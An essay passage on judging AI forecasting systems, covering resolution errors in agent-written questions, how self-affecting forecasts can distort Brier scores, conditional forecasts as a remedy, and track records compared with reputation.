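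Clear wording doesn't prevent all errors. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and settle them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that the agents settled about 95% correctly. At that error rate, someone who knew every true answer would have a Brier score of 0.05 instead of zero, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. A clear question may also differ from the one its author meant to ask.

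A published prediction can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster says 0%, and each percentage point she adds to her forecast frightens depositors enough to raise the true chance by 0.8 points. A forecast of 50% is then exactly right, because it makes the true chance 50%, but its expected Brier score is 0.25. Forecasting 100% would raise the true chance to 90% and give her a better expected score of 0.10. Forecasting 0% would give her the same 0.10 and leave the bank much safer. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event, and here she could get a better score than the accurate forecast would by causing a bank run.

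The error can also go the other way, when a warning leads people to prevent a disaster and so makes the forecaster look wrong. Tournaments largely avoid both problems because few people act on the forecasts. If governments and investors come to rely on AI forecasts, both will be harder to avoid.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies conditional forecasts as a remedy. In the bank example, the forecaster would give one probability of failure assuming depositors withdraw their money and another assuming they don't. If her forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, it can still influence what depositors do, but it no longer changes the probabilities she is estimating. But testers can score only the estimate whose condition comes true, and the forecast helps determine which one that is.

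### A scored record compared with a reputation

Trusting an expert because of her reputation also means assuming that her skill on tested questions carries over to untested ones. Someone who accepts a professor's view of a proposed law often makes this assumption without any measured record of the professor's skill. Experience with unscored questions doesn't help an expert much, because she seldom gets the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable judgment. A scored record at least provides evidence of skill on the tested questions, which a reputation may not. The Hindustan Times points out that scores make it easier to weed out charlatans and reports that Preseen is trying to score news pundits to decide which of them its system should use.

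A system's record is most useful when the scored questions resemble the unscored one. A foundation considering a grant could check how well a system predicted the results of projects the foundation funded earlier. This would test only half of the causal comparison, because it wouldn't test predictions of what those projects would have achieved without the money. But it would be better evidence than the system's score on election forecasts or the reputation of an adviser whose predictions nobody has recorded.

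Outcome tests can also help with questions of value, but only with the factual part. Astral Codex Ten suggests that accuracy on forecasting benchmarks could certify a method AI systems use to form opinions. A voter could reasonably ask a system using such a method how each party's tax plan would affect prices and jobs. She would still have to decide how much weight to give each, and forecasting scores don't test that decision.
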